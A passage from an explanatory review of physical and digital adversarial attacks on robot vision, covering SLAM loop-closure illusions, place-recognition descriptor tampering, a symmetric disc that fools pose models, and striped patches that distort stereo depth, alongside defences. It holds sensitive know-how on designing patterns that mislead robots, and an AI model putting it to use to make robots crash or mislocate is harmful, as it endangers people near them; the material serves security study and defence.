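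For map-point manipulation, the search accepts keyframes with a ratio above 0.6 or fewer than 20 matches. The motorway keyframe appears to meet neither condition, but the attack on it still worked, cutting the map points from 56 to 21. Because the search selects the weakest moments on a route, the success rates don't apply to an object placed at random.

Xu and colleagues tested the attacks on ORB-SLAM2, ORB-SLAM3 and DynaSLAM using recorded images from four public datasets, repeating each attack 20 times. In a motorway recording, one object hid 7 of 16 usable matches and forced relocalisation. In a street recording, a truck carrying the same patches appeared at two junctions, and the software moved the car's estimated position to the wrong junction.

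The attacks' success depended strongly on the surroundings. Relocalisation attacks worked easily in a dark hall where most map points lay on a few bright windows. Illusions were hard to produce in the two indoor datasets because, according to Xu and colleagues, each covered only one hall with few similar-looking places.

### Tests with a physical robot

For the physical tests, Xu and colleagues used a wheeled robot with a GoPro camera running ORB-SLAM3. They recorded the robot's surroundings, searched the recording for vulnerable places, and then had the robot drive through those places on its own.

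| Attack | Object in the scene | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pose deviation, indoor corner | Projected picture that began to move after the software had mapped it | Estimated position shifted sideways, and the robot hit a wall while correcting its course |
| Relocalisation, indoor corridor | Second robot carrying white paper in front of the first | Fewer than 10 map points left, and about 12 seconds to relocalise |
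| Map-point manipulation, laboratory | Traffic cone and patterned whiteboard, added before the second lap | Software missed a true closure |
| Illusion, outdoor corridor | Identical patterned whiteboards in two similar places | Software closed a false loop and drew a wrong map |

The collision was a physical, closed-loop demonstration, but it depended on a picture that moved, which a printed poster cannot do. The boards in the illusion test stayed still, as a poster would. Both places had long white walls with few map points of their own, which probably gave the boards more influence.

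Xu and colleagues then varied the image resolution, the robot's speed, its route and whether a person walked in front of it, with 20 runs per condition. They simulated the higher speeds by dropping frames from a recorded video, so those runs were not closed-loop tests. The attacks remained effective when the person walked past and when the robot approached from another direction. Relocalisation attacks worked better when there were fewer map points to hide.

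The paper contradicts itself on how the number of map points affects the illusion attack. It explains that fewer map points mean fewer matches between the two places, so the false closure fails. It then states that success decreases as the number of map points increases. The explanation is more plausible.

### What "controllable" means

Xu and colleagues call the attack controllable because it starts from a false pose that the attacker chooses. In their formulation, the attacker looks for the smallest set of objects that produces this pose:

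$$\min_S |S|\quad\text{subject to}\quad G(s,k,m)=p'$$

Here $S$ is the set of added objects, $s$ are the features the camera finds on them, $k$ are the genuine features, and $m$ are the map points projected into the image. $G$ is the pose optimiser, and $p'$ is the chosen false pose.

The published algorithm solves an easier problem, since it doesn't take $p'$ as an input. It selects dense clusters of map points and, for attacks that shift features, places each false feature as far from the true one as the matcher's search radius allows. It shifts them all in the same direction so that the matches pass the filter on feature rotation. An attacker can therefore choose roughly which way the estimate moves, but the algorithm has no step for setting how far it moves.

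The search radius also limits how much error one frame can introduce. Xu and colleagues give it as 15 pixels for all three systems. On the parcel robot's camera, that equals a turn of about 2.3 degrees, or a sideways movement of 12 centimetres if the features are three metres away. A larger error has to build up over many frames, during which local mapping may correct it.

Xu and colleagues report success rates but no distances between the chosen pose and the one the software produced. The physical pose-deviation test aimed to cause a crash, which many different false poses could have caused. The evidence therefore supports control over the kind of failure and the general direction of the error, but not centimetre-level control. An illusion gives the attacker the most control over the false position, because the robot's estimate jumps to wherever the matching object stands, but the paper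 gives no error in metres for this case either.

### Attacks on the data behind place recognition

Malone and colleagues studied attacks that overwrite part of an image's descriptor, the long vector that summarises the whole image in place recognition. The replacement numbers were a single repeated value, random values, values from an earlier camera image, or values from a stored reference image. They either scattered the changes or kept them in one block, which makes eight attack types. They made the changes after a neural network had processed the image, so the results do not show what a patch in front of a camera would do.

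Repeated and random values had little effect on any of the three recognition networks tested. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost equally far from every stored place, so it doesn't favour a wrong one. Values from stored images were the most damaging, particularly in an office building where many corridors looked alike.

With the attack types mixed at random, errors jumped when the attack altered between 40% and 50% of the descriptor. A simplified calculation for copied reference values suggests why. Suppose the attacker replaces a fraction $a$ of the query's descriptor with values from the wrong place $B$, while the robot is at place $A$. The squared distances from the altered query $q'$ are then roughly

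$$\lVert q'-A\rVert^2\approx aD^2+(1-a)\varepsilon^2,\qquad \lVert q'-B\rVert^2\approx(1-a)D^2$$

where $D^2$ is the squared distance between the descriptors of the two places and $\varepsilon^2$ is the distance between the clean query and its own reference image. Place $B$ becomes the better match when

$$a>\frac{D^2-\varepsilon^2}{2D^2-\varepsilon^2}$$

This threshold is 50% if the clean query matches its reference image perfectly, and 40% if $\varepsilon^2$ is a third of $D^2$. One object can affect many of the numbers in a descriptor, so half of a descriptor does not correspond to half of an image, and an attacker can't use the threshold to work out how large a poster would have to be.

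Malone and colleagues also tested pixel changes too subtle for most people to notice, using images from a recorded drive through Oxford. They computed the changes using one recognition network, MixVPR, whose share of correct first matches fell from 86.2% to 24.5%. The same altered images reduced the share from 84.8% to 67.9% for a newer network, SALAD, and from 68.0% to 45.6% for the older NetVLAD. The attack used the true locations of the images, which a real attacker might not know exactly.

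### Detectors that change how the robot drives

Malone and colleagues then asked how good an attack detector would have to be to help a robot. They simulated a detector instead of building one. It raised alarms at random, with one fixed probability for attacked images and another for clean ones. The robot ignored position estimates that triggered an alarm.

The simulated route had zones where one speed, fast or slow, was "safe", but the robot did not know which. An attack affected 10% of images at the safe speed and 70% at the other. After ten alarms, the robot tried each speed for ten images and kept the one with fewer alarms. The table gives the position error along the route for detectors that caught 75% or 95% of attacks, with false alarms on 25% or 5% of clean images.

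| Network and place | Mean error, no detector | Mean, 75% detector | Mean, 95% detector | Maximum, none → 95% detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD, office | 0.60 m | 0.25 m | 0.16 m | 35.32 → 32.45 m |
| SALAD, campus | 0.65 m | 0.38 m | 0.29 m | 80.80 → 78.61 m |
| NetVLAD, office | 1.35 m | 0.69 m | 0.49 m | 35.50 → 34.23 m |
| NetVLAD, campus | 1.44 m | 0.57 m | 0.35 m | 81.59 → 81.59 m |

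A detector that missed a quarter of the attacks cut the mean error roughly in half, but even the best detector barely changed the maximum error. If the robot always drove at the safe speed and the detector caught 95% of attacks, about five in every thousand images would still contain an undetected attack. One such image can put the robot's estimated position in a different part of the building. The maximum error matters more than the mean for loop closure, because accepting one false match can distort the map.

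The scenario also favours the detector. Malone and colleagues use speed to represent any choice the robot can make, such as its sensors or its route, but changing speed would not get a parcel robot away from a poster. The simulated detector makes an independent random decision for each image. A real detector that misses a poster once would probably miss it again in the next frame, because the two images are nearly the same.

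### An attack on compressed image retrieval

*Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation* (Li and Shang, 2026) targets the compressed descriptors that robots with little memory often store. The compression method, *product quantisation*, cuts the descriptor into sections and replaces each section with the number of the nearest entry in a codebook. With eight sections and 256 entries per codebook, a descriptor of 4,096 numbers becomes a 64-bit code. If a section lies near the boundary between two entries, a small change can switch it to a different code.

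Choosing the nearest codebook entry gives no useful gradient, because small changes usually leave the choice the same until it abruptly switches. Li and Shang therefore replace the choice with smooth probabilities over all the entries. The attack disturbs those probabilities by altering each pixel in the image by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. It is a white-box attack because it requires access to the network and the codebooks.

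On a large set of street images from Pittsburgh, the share of correct first matches fell from 85.2% to 47.1% for 32-bit codes. The paper's text gives 36.9% instead of 47.1%, but its table lists 36.9% under 16-bit codes. With 64-bit codes, the share fell from 87.5% to 54.8%, so longer codes reduced the drop but did not eliminate it.

Li and Shang also tested the attack outdoors on a wheeled robot and a drone, and it increased the localisation error on both. Software running on the robots' own computers injected the changes into the localisation process once a second. The attack used no physical pattern, and someone who can only hang a poster on a wall could not carry it out.

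### Checks before a closure enters the map

*AEROS* (2021), a paper on pose-graph optimisation, divides defences against false closures into checks that run before a closure enters the graph and optimisers that tolerate false ones already in it. It argues that the checks need tuning for each application.

Geometric verification removes most accidental lookalikes, but Ikram and colleagues showed that it does not remove two copies of the same patch. One improvement is to check the surroundings of the matching points. The method tested in the two offices does this by comparing which objects the camera has seen together, and it rejected the false closure because the other objects around the posters differed. It would work less well in a building where every office has the same furniture, a setting that Xu and colleagues name as a good one for an illusion attack.

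Sequence checks require several images in a row to match the same stretch of the map. They should work well against Li and Shang's robot attack, where the camera took ten frames a second and the injection happened only once. The sequence would have to extend well beyond a poster that stays in view for several metres, and the software would then miss loop closures where two routes only cross.

The robot's own motion provides another check. *ROVER* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the trajectory to verify closures in repetitive environments, where appearance alone is unreliable. In the 20-metre example, the false closure would require every 5-metre step to have been only 1 metre long, which no reasonable odometry error could explain. But the check weakens as drift accumulates. A robot whose odometry drifts by 5% could be 10 metres off after 200 metres, so a false closure that moves it by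 one office door would look plausible.

Xu and colleagues suggest making the software less predictable by randomly choosing among the good candidates for each match or randomly leaving out some matches. They acknowledge that the random choice makes SLAM less robust and that leaving out matches makes relocalisation more likely. Neither measure would help much against a false closure in which nearly all the matches agree.

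### Optimisers that can switch off a closure

Suenderhauf and Protzel developed an optimiser that can identify and reject wrong closures itself, so place recognition no longer has to be right every time. A common way to do this gives each closure a switch $s$ between 0 and 1, which the optimiser adjusts along with the poses. If the closure disagrees with the poses by $r$, it contributes

$$s^2r^2+\xi(1-s)^2$$

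to the total cost, where $\xi$ is the price of ignoring it completely. For a given disagreement, the best setting is $s=\xi/(\xi+r^2)$. The contribution is then $\xi r^2/(\xi+r^2)$, which never exceeds $\xi$.

With $\xi=1$, the false closure in the 20-metre example gets a switch value of about 0.0025, and the last pose moves by less than a millimetre instead of 16 metres. The true closure in the 10-metre return trip keeps a value of about 0.99, so it still corrects the drift.

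The method is less reliable when several false closures agree on a small error. Suppose a false closure puts the parcel robot 3 metres back, at the previous office door. Accepting it completely means changing the four odometry steps by 0.75 metres each, for a total penalty of 2.25, while ignoring it adds a penalty of less than 1. The optimiser should therefore switch off a single closure of this kind. If three keyframes produce closures with the same error, the penalty is about 2.6 for ignoring them all and about 2.1 for accepting them, so the false map has the lowest penalty. A poster that stays in view for several keyframes could produce that many closures. More accurate odometry would raise the number needed, but a longer route would lower it.

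Switching off a link later would not separate the map points that ORB-SLAM merged as duplicates when it closed the loop. A system with an optimiser that can switch off links would have to delay the merging or keep enough information to undo it.

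## Attacks on models that recover camera pose from sets of images

Some systems, unlike visual odometry, take a whole set of images at once and estimate all the camera poses and the scene's shape together. One printed pattern has misled several of these systems when placed in front of real cameras, but most published attacks alter the image files.

### How a set of images becomes a set of poses

The classical method is *structure from motion*. *PatchPoison* (Wadekar, Bachina and colleagues, 2026) describes how COLMAP, the most common software for the task, does this. The steps resemble ORB-SLAM's, from matching distinctive points to bundle adjustment, but the images don't have to come from a video.

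Structure from motion needs many overlapping views and often fails with a handful of photographs from widely separated positions. DUSt3R, a neural network, works better on such sets. It takes two images at a time and predicts a 3D point for every pixel, giving the points of both images in the first camera's coordinates. A separate alignment step then merges the pairs and produces the poses. *VGGT* (2025) takes between one and hundreds of images and outputs camera poses, depth maps, 3D points and point tracks in a single pass, typically in under a second. Its successor, *VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), improved on the best previous camera accuracy by 77% on Sintel, a benchmark made from an animated film.

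Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* that researchers have already built SLAM and 3D tracking systems on VGGT. In *DVGT*, Zuo, Xie and colleagues (2025) designed a related model for self-driving cars that reconstructs the scene in metres from several cameras' images, without being given the cameras' poses. A parcel robot could use such a model to build its first map of a floor, or to find its position from a few images after losing track of it.

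Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) found in *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Data Priors in VGGT* that VGGT learns to match points between views, although it has no built-in matching step. Lookalike textures could therefore mislead it much as they mislead older software. Han, Hong and colleagues (2026) write in *Emergent Outlier View Rejection in Visual Geometry Grounded Transformers* that one-pass models also lack an explicit step for checking the geometry and discarding what doesn't fit. They found that such a model can learn to disregard unrelated images, but that would not help against a pattern that appears in every image.

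### A disc that looks the same from twelve sides

The *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack*, presented at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025, targets sets of photographs of an object on a table. The attacker places a printed disc made up of 12 identical wedges under the object.

Suppose a camera photographs the disc, then moves 30 degrees around it at the same height and distance. Each segment now appears exactly where its neighbour was, so the disc looks unchanged. After a move of 40 degrees, it looks as it would after 10. If $D(\varphi)$ is the disc's appearance from angle $\varphi$, then

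$$D(\varphi)=D(\varphi+30^\circ k),\qquad k=0,1,\dots,11$$

The disc therefore fits twelve camera positions equally well, one of which is always within 15 degrees of where the camera started. Only the object and the room beyond the disc show which position is correct.

Five cameras spaced evenly around the disc would be at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. Their images of the disc would look the same if they were instead at 0, 12, −6, 6 and −12 degrees, all within a 24-degree arc. Software that chose the second set of positions would get the rotation between every pair of cameras wrong by at least 60 degrees. A blank disc would be just as ambiguous, but it would give the software nothing to match, whereas the patterned disc produces many good matches that are all consistent with the wrong positions.

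The disc's symmetry hides only the camera's movement around it. The model can still detect when the camera moves closer, because the disc looks larger, and when the camera moves higher, because the disc's outline becomes rounder.

### Making two cameras seem to face the same way

A disc made from segments of an ordinary tabletop texture already misleads the models. To strengthen the effect, the researchers optimised the segment in a white-box attack on DUSt3R. Computing gradients through DUSt3R's alignment step is very difficult, so they worked with its predicted 3D points instead.

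Each point has three coordinates: right, down and forward. For each coordinate, the optimiser finds the direction across the image in which the values on the disc increase. It does this by dividing the disc's pixels into two halves, comparing the average values of the halves, and repeating the comparison with a perpendicular dividing line. The result is an arrow $\bar\tau_i$, averaged over three such pairs of lines because the object covers part of the disc. For two images $a$ and $b$, the optimiser then maximises the orientation-consistency loss

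$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\frac{\bar\tau_i^{\,a}\cdot\bar\tau_i^{\,b}}{\lVert\bar\tau_i^{\,a}\rVert\,\lVert\bar\tau_i^{\,b}\rVert}$$

When two cameras are a quarter-turn apart, the edge of the disc farthest from the first camera is at the top of the first image and at the side of the second. Both sets of points use the first camera's coordinates, so the forward coordinate increases upwards in the first image and sideways in the second. The arrows for these two directions are at right angles and add nothing to $L$. If DUSt3R instead gives both cameras the same orientation, all the arrows line up and $L$ reaches its maximum of 3.

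In one experiment, the optimiser could change the whole disc freely instead of repeating one segment. The pattern still developed an approximate six-fold symmetry, which is good evidence that symmetry itself confuses the model.

Repetition without this rotational symmetry misleads DUSt3R much less. In simulation, the researchers covered discs with ten everyday textures, including tiles and woven fabric, and DUSt3R estimated the rotation between cameras to within 15 degrees for 82% to 99% of pairs. When they cut the same textures into 12 repeated segments, the share fell to between 31% and 70%. The share was 22% with the optimised segment.

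### The disc in front of real cameras

For the physical test, the researchers printed discs 30 and 40 centimetres across and placed 24 objects on them in turn, including model animals, fruit and vehicles. Five fixed cameras, spaced evenly around the disc and 20 to 50 centimetres away, photographed each object. The table gives the share of camera pairs with a rotation error below 15 degrees. The last column is a similarity score that approaches 1 as the predicted rotations between cameras become more alike.

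| Model | Ordinary texture | Ordinary texture in 12 segments | Optimised segments | Similarity, ordinary → optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R | 100% | 32% | 0% | 0.62 → 0.94 |
| MASt3R | 99% | 45% | 6% | 0.62 → 0.86 |
| Ray Diffusion | 79% | 29% | 6% | 0.62 → 0.69 |
| Ray Regression | 79% | 27% | 10% | 0.62 → 0.66 |
| RelPose++ | 57% | 30% | 20% | 0.62 → 0.66 |
| PoseDiffusion | 64% | 19% | 14% | 0.62 → 0.65 |

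Position estimates also became less accurate. DUSt3R estimated the direction from one camera to the other to within 15 degrees for only 2% of image pairs, down from 100%.

The researchers designed the pattern using only DUSt3R, yet it worked on all six models. By contrast, Qiao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *AdvSplat* that faint noise computed for one reconstruction model barely affected another. The disc probably transfers better because its symmetry is in the photographs whichever model processes them, whereas the noise exploits details of one network.

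The supplement to the *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* says that the disc also pushes most of the other models' estimates towards a single direction. The similarity scores support this for MASt3R, a close relative of DUSt3R, but hardly at all for the other four, whose pose estimates were poor but did not show the cameras facing the same way.

DUSt3R did worse with real cameras than in simulation, where its error stayed within 15 degrees for 22% of camera pairs. The simulated cameras were placed at random angles, so some pairs were close together, and a model that treated them as facing the same way was right by chance. The real cameras were evenly spaced, so the physical test had no such pairs.

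The researchers also tested COLMAP with learned feature matching. With the ordinary texture, it produced a pose for 59% of the images, and 1% of the resulting pairs had a rotation error below 30 degrees. With the segmented discs, it produced poses for 97% to 99% of the images, nearly all of them wrong. The discs could hardly reduce accuracy that was already so low, but they made the software report success more often, so a robot would get no warning of the errors.

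This physical demonstration used fixed cameras. No robot took part, and nothing acted on the estimated poses. A robot with a video camera would often avoid the ambiguity. If it circles the disc one metre from the centre at one metre per second, recording 20 frames a second, it moves about 3 degrees between frames. This is well below 15 degrees, so software that compares successive frames could follow the disc correctly. The danger arises when the images are further apart, as when a robot approaches from a new side, relocalises from a few stored images, or combines its images with another robot's.

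The disc also has to fill much of the picture. According to the supplement, pose estimation depends on texture in many parts of the image, so small patches are largely ineffective. The simulated cameras were two to three disc radii from the centre, so a robot three metres away would need a disc two to three metres across. A floor decoration in a lobby could be that large, but a camera half a metre above the floor would view it at less than 10 degrees to the floor, just outside the tested range, and the disc would appear about six times as wide as it is tall.

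### A checkerboard fixed to the image

Wadekar and colleagues designed PatchPoison to protect the privacy of people who share photographs of their homes but may not want strangers to build 3D models from them. Before sharing a set of images, they add a small checkerboard to the same corner of each one. COLMAP detects many corner features in the checkerboard and matches them confidently from image to image. Nearby points stay at the same pixels only if the camera is still, so these matches all wrongly indicate that the camera never moved. The matches on the real scene fit the true motion, and bundle adjustment produces a compromise that fits neither.

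The test used eight synthetic scenes and measured how closely pictures rendered from the resulting 3D model matched the input images. A checkerboard of 12 by 12 pixels, about 0.02% of the image, lowered the score from 33.0 to 18.1 decibels. Adding a larger checkerboard to only half the images also ruined the model, while adding it to a quarter gave inconsistent results. Wadekar and colleagues do not report pose errors in degrees or metres, so the poor pictures are only indirect evidence of how wrong the poses were.

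The evidence from real scenes is weaker. The score compares the rendered pictures with images that contain the checkerboard, so even a perfect model of the scene would lose points for leaving it out. With a checkerboard an eighth of the image's width, a perfect model would score 21.1 decibels, and the actual score was 21.5. With one a quarter of the width, the figures were 15.1 and 15.6. The low scores may therefore come mostly from the missing checkerboard. The 12-pixel result doesn't have this problem, since a perfect model would have scored 39.0. In the real scenes, a second similarity measure did fall below that of a perfect model, but the study gives no clean results for these scenes to compare it with.

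Wadekar and colleagues acknowledge that the checkerboard is less effective among rich natural textures. They expect models such as DUSt3R to resist it better than COLMAP, but did not test this.

### Coordinated noise against VGGT

In August 2026, Song and colleagues published an attack on VGGT that adds faint noise to every frame. They trained a second network, the generator, which takes all the images of a scene together and outputs separate noise for each. Training required full access to VGGT and rewarded noise that pulled the predicted 3D points towards the origin:

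$$L_{\text{adv}}=\frac{1}{|\hat P|}\sum_{p\in\hat P}\lVert p\rVert$$

Here $\hat P$ is the set of predicted points, and the generator learns to make $L_{\text{adv}}$ small. The table gives the point error, which is the distance between the 3D points VGGT predicts from clean images and those it predicts from altered images. CO3D contains photographs of everyday objects, and LLFF of larger real scenes.

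| Change to the images | CO3D, 8 images | CO3D, 25 images | LLFF, 8 images | LLFF, 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| One fixed pattern on every image | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| Noise optimised for each scene in 20 steps | 1.96 | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.93 |
| Noise from the generator | 2.01 | 2.05 | 1.86 | 1.91 |

The generator caused roughly three times as much error as random noise on CO3D and twice as much on LLFF. Optimising noise for each scene was slightly more damaging on LLFF with 25 images, although Song and colleagues say the generator did the most damage in every setting. The generator's main advantage is speed. It needs at most half a second per scene, while the 20-step method needs 25 to 200 seconds.

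The generator also makes VGGT's depth maps and camera poses significantly worse, although it was trained to attack only the 3D points. Song and colleagues show this in charts and give no error figures in the text. They attribute the effect to the shared network that computes all of VGGT's outputs. A robot couldn't rely on VGGT's depth maps to check VGGT's camera poses, because the same disturbance can corrupt both.

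Coordination between frames mattered more as the number of images grew. When the generator lacked the part that compares views, VGGT partly recovered the shape of the scene from 32 images.

### Could a single object cause these changes?

A point $X$ on a stationary printed surface has one colour, $c(X)$. Apart from changes in lighting and reflections, every image in which the point is visible must therefore satisfy

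$$I'_t(\pi(T_tX))\approx c(X)$$

where $T_t$ is the camera pose for image $t$ and $\pi$ is the projection onto the sensor. The object also leaves the rest of the scene as it was. The kaleidoscopic disc meets these conditions, since the researchers printed one and photographed it.

PatchPoison's checkerboard has to stay at the same pixels while the camera moves, which a poster on a wall can't do. It would have to move with the camera, perhaps as a sticker on the lens cover or on a part of the robot that the camera can see. The attacker would need to touch the robot to attach it, and a sticker on the lens cover would be badly out of focus. A second robot driving ahead could keep a checkerboard in roughly the same part of the picture, as one did with white paper in Xu and colleagues' relocalisation test, but the checkerboard would shift whenever either robot turned. Wadekar and colleagues tested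 only checkerboards inserted digitally into the images.

*PoInit-of-View* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) attacks structure from motion by making the same physical point look different from one image to the next, so that matching between images fails. These changes are even further from what a printed pattern can produce.

The noise used against VGGT covers the whole image and differs from frame to frame, so no single object would produce it. Song and colleagues describe the noise as consistent across views, but nothing in its training makes the changes fit onto one surface. The fixed pattern in their comparison is a little closer to a printed pattern, and it was no more damaging than random noise on CO3D. That result doesn't rule out a physical attack, because the fixed pattern was faint and stayed at the same pixels, whereas a print could be large and conspicuous.

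Song and colleagues call their method a serious threat to real-world uses of VGGT and mention robot navigation. To use it, an attacker would have to change the images between the camera and the model, and someone with that much access could replace them altogether. The results show that VGGT is sensitive to small, well-chosen changes, but it is not yet known whether a pattern in a room can exploit that sensitivity. The kaleidoscopic disc would be an obvious first test, since VGGT was not among the six models it was tested on.

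## Patterns that make obstacles appear nearer or farther

The manufacturer fixes the positions of a stereo camera's two lenses, so its software doesn't have to estimate them, as models that recover poses from sets of images do. Repeated patterns can still cause errors in its distance estimates, and therefore in object localisation.

### From a shift in pixels to a distance

Suppose the parcel robot has two identical cameras side by side, a distance $B$ apart. This distance is the *baseline*. Both cameras point straight ahead and have a focal length of $f$ pixels. A point at distance $Z$, and $X$ to the right of the left camera, appears $fX/Z$ pixels right of centre in the left image and $f(X-B)/Z$ pixels right of centre in the right image. The disparity $d$ is the difference between the two:

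$$d=\frac{fB}{Z},\qquad\text{so}\qquad Z=\frac{fB}{d}$$

For a stereo camera with focal length $f=700$ pixels and baseline $B=0.12$ metres, a box 6 metres away has a disparity of $fB/6=14$ pixels. A one-pixel error would place the box at 5.6 or 6.5 metres, an error that a robot can usually tolerate at that range.

To find the disparity, the software takes a small piece of the left image and compares it with pieces along the same row of the right image. It gives each shift a matching cost, which is low when the two pieces look alike, and keeps the shift with the lowest cost. On a repeated pattern, several shifts look about equally good. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, write this as

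$$C(x,d)\approx C(x,d+ns)$$

where $C(x,d)$ is the cost of shift $d$ at pixel $x$, $s$ is the spacing of the pattern in pixels, and $n$ is any whole number. If the box has vertical stripes that appear 7 pixels apart, a match one stripe off gives a disparity of 21 or 7 pixels instead of 14. The software then places the box at 4 metres or 12 metres, and slight differences in noise or lighting can determine which match it picks.

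Horizontal stripes cause the aperture problem. They look the same at every shift along the row, so they provide almost no information about distance.

### How the error changes with distance and angle

As the robot approaches the box, the stripes look further apart and the true disparity grows. These two changes cancel out. If the stripes are $p$ metres apart on a surface facing the cameras, their spacing in the image is $s=fp/Z$, and a match $n$ stripes off has the disparity

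$$d'=\frac{fB}{Z}+n\frac{fp}{Z}=\frac{f(B+np)}{Z}$$

The false distance is $Z'=fB/d'$, and therefore

$$\frac{Z'}{Z}=\frac{B}{B+np}$$

The ratio depends only on the baseline and the physical spacing of the stripes. In the example, stripes spaced 7 pixels apart at 6 metres are physically 6 centimetres apart, half the baseline, so the box appears at either two-thirds or twice its true distance. A box 3 metres away appears at 2 or 6 metres, and one 1.5 metres away appears at 1 or 3 metres.

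Stripes spaced wider apart than the baseline can only make a surface look nearer, because matching a stripe to the wrong one in the other direction would give a negative disparity, which no object in front of the cameras can have.

If the surface turns away from the cameras by an angle $\theta$ about a vertical axis, the stripes look closer together. For a surface straight ahead, the ratio becomes approximately

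$$\frac{Z'}{Z}\approx\frac{B}{B+np\cos\theta}$$

At 60 degrees, stripes 6 centimetres apart act like stripes 3 centimetres apart, so the box at 6 metres appears at about 4.8 or 8 metres. The angle also puts neighbouring stripes at slightly different distances, but here that changes the result by only about 1%.

A pattern on the side wall of a corridor produces a less predictable error than one on a surface facing the robot. The angle between the wall and the line of sight changes as the robot moves, so the ratio of apparent to true distance changes too. If the wall is one metre to the side, the same stripes can make a point 6 metres ahead appear 7% too near and a point 2 metres ahead appear 18% too near.

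### Fences, grilles and blinds

Ordinary objects cause the same errors. In *Mitigation of Repetitive Pattern Effect of Intel RealSense Depth Cameras D400 Series*, Zhao, Nie and colleagues name fences, wire grids, ventilation louvres, window blinds and reflective pipes. They report that the affected pixels show too short a distance or none at all, and that robots may react to "ghost objects" in front of the real ones. The lack of readings that are too long fits the geometry, because the lenses of the D435, a camera in this series, are only about 5 centimetres apart, and many fences and grilles have wider gaps.

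These cameras project a pattern of infrared light that adds texture to blank surfaces and helps to tell one slat of a blind from the next. Bright sunlight can wash out the pattern, and then even lines printed on a flat surface can cause errors. A filter that blocks some visible light makes the projected pattern stand out again. Intel sells a version of the camera with this filter, partly to address problems that mobile robots had with reflections and repetitive patterns.

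Like some feature matchers, the camera's processor can discard a pixel whose second-best match is almost as good as the best. Robot builders discuss a similar setting for another brand of camera in the forum thread *Wrong depth estimation cased by repetitive patterns*. In their images, the grilles of a fridge and a door appeared much closer than they were, which could stop a robot. One user said that making the confidence threshold much stricter "helped immensely", although that user's robot needed only a rough scan for obstacles.

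Discarding doubtful pixels removes the ghost but leaves a hole where the real fence is. In a cost map like Nav2's, a pixel without a distance adds no obstacle. Instead of stopping unnecessarily, the robot could then fail to avoid the fence, unless the planner treats the hole as unknown space or another sensor detects the fence.

### The University of Florida study

Sara Rampazzi's team at the University of Florida worked with two universities in Japan to study repeated patterns as both a security and a safety problem. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that the team found the same weakness in multiple sensors, conventional algorithms and neural models. The team was due to present the work at the ACM CCS security conference in November 2026.

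It may seem surprising that neural models have this weakness, since they learn from examples and could in principle recognise a fence. But most of them still compare the two images shift by shift. Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, divide the process into four stages:

1. The network converts each image into a grid of features.
2. It builds a *cost volume*, a table of matching costs for every pixel at every possible disparity.
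3. It smooths the table using information from nearby pixels.
4. It turns the costs into probabilities and averages the disparities, weighted by those probabilities.

A repeated pattern creates several likely disparities in the second stage, and averaging them can increase the error. If a network gives equal probability to disparities of 14 and 7 pixels, it outputs 10.5 pixels and places the box at 8 metres, which matches neither alignment of the stripes.

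In the physical test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system, using real sensors, judged part of the surface to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The university's account gives no distances or success rates and leaves unclear whether the autonomous vehicle braked, so it doesn't establish a closed-loop result.

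Rampazzi's team also developed two defences. For conventional algorithms, the team changed the software so that it recognises repeated patterns and does not select a wrong depth. For neural systems, they modified the models to respond differently to such patterns. They tested the defences in simulation and with a real vehicle at a controlled test site. Rampazzi contrasts this approach with adding more training data.

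Defences that look for low matching costs at regular intervals are preferable because they would not need an example of every pattern. A striped fence and a tiled wall look different, but both produce these intervals. An attacker would also find it hard to hide the intervals without losing the ambiguity that makes the attack work. Deciding what the system should do after it detects the ambiguity is harder, because knowing that 4, 6 and 12 metres are all possible does not tell the robot which is right.

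### Why a patch needs gaps between its repeats

An attacker's patch usually covers a small part of the view, while a fence can fill much of it. Xing and colleagues found that simply repeating a pattern is not enough to make a patch work. They edited patches into recorded driving images from KITTI and ran RAFT-Stereo, a neural stereo model, on the edited images. In one example, the patch was 7 metres from the cameras.

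| Pattern on the patch | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| Plain repeated texture | 7.1 m |
| Repeats with horizontal gaps | 7.2 m |
| Repeats with vertical gaps | 12.7 m |
| Repeats with both | 14.1 m |

Xing and colleagues conclude that plain repeats create too little ambiguity within a small patch. The patch's border probably helps the software, because the edge between the pattern and the wall behind it matches at only one shift, and smoothing can spread that correct match inwards. The reason gaps make such a difference is less clear. Stereo networks usually match lower-resolution versions of the images, in which fine texture may blur into an even grey while bold gaps remain visible.

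Plain repeats work badly when printed, as the paper emphasises, but printing can be only part of the reason because the table shows that they already fail in edited images.

This result appears to conflict with the Florida team's report that a small pattern could be enough. However, a checkerboard alternates filled and empty squares, so it is more like the spaced patterns than a dense repeated texture. The aims also differ, because triggering braking only requires part of a surface to appear nearer, whereas DepthVanish is meant to make the whole patch look infinitely far away.

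Fixed gaps worked poorly at close range, so Xing and colleagues used an optimiser to design the pattern. It adjusts a single tile, which the software repeats across the patch. The main objective is to change the estimated depth as much as possible. A second term pushes every pixel towards pure black or white, and a third penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, so the tile develops bold shapes with clean edges instead of speckle.

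The next table shows the share of patch pixels that each model placed much too far away, again in edited KITTI images. In the first column of results, the patch is noise from an earlier attack designed for whole images.

| Stereo model | Noise designed for whole images | Optimised texture, fixed gaps | DepthVanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 6% | 3% | 55% |
| DeepPruner | 8% | 55% | 97% |
| STTR | 5% | 5% | 92% |

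Although the fixed-gap patch had only a 5% success rate on STTR, it produced an average disparity error of 45 pixels, so many of its errors were probably too small to meet the study's threshold for a vanished object.

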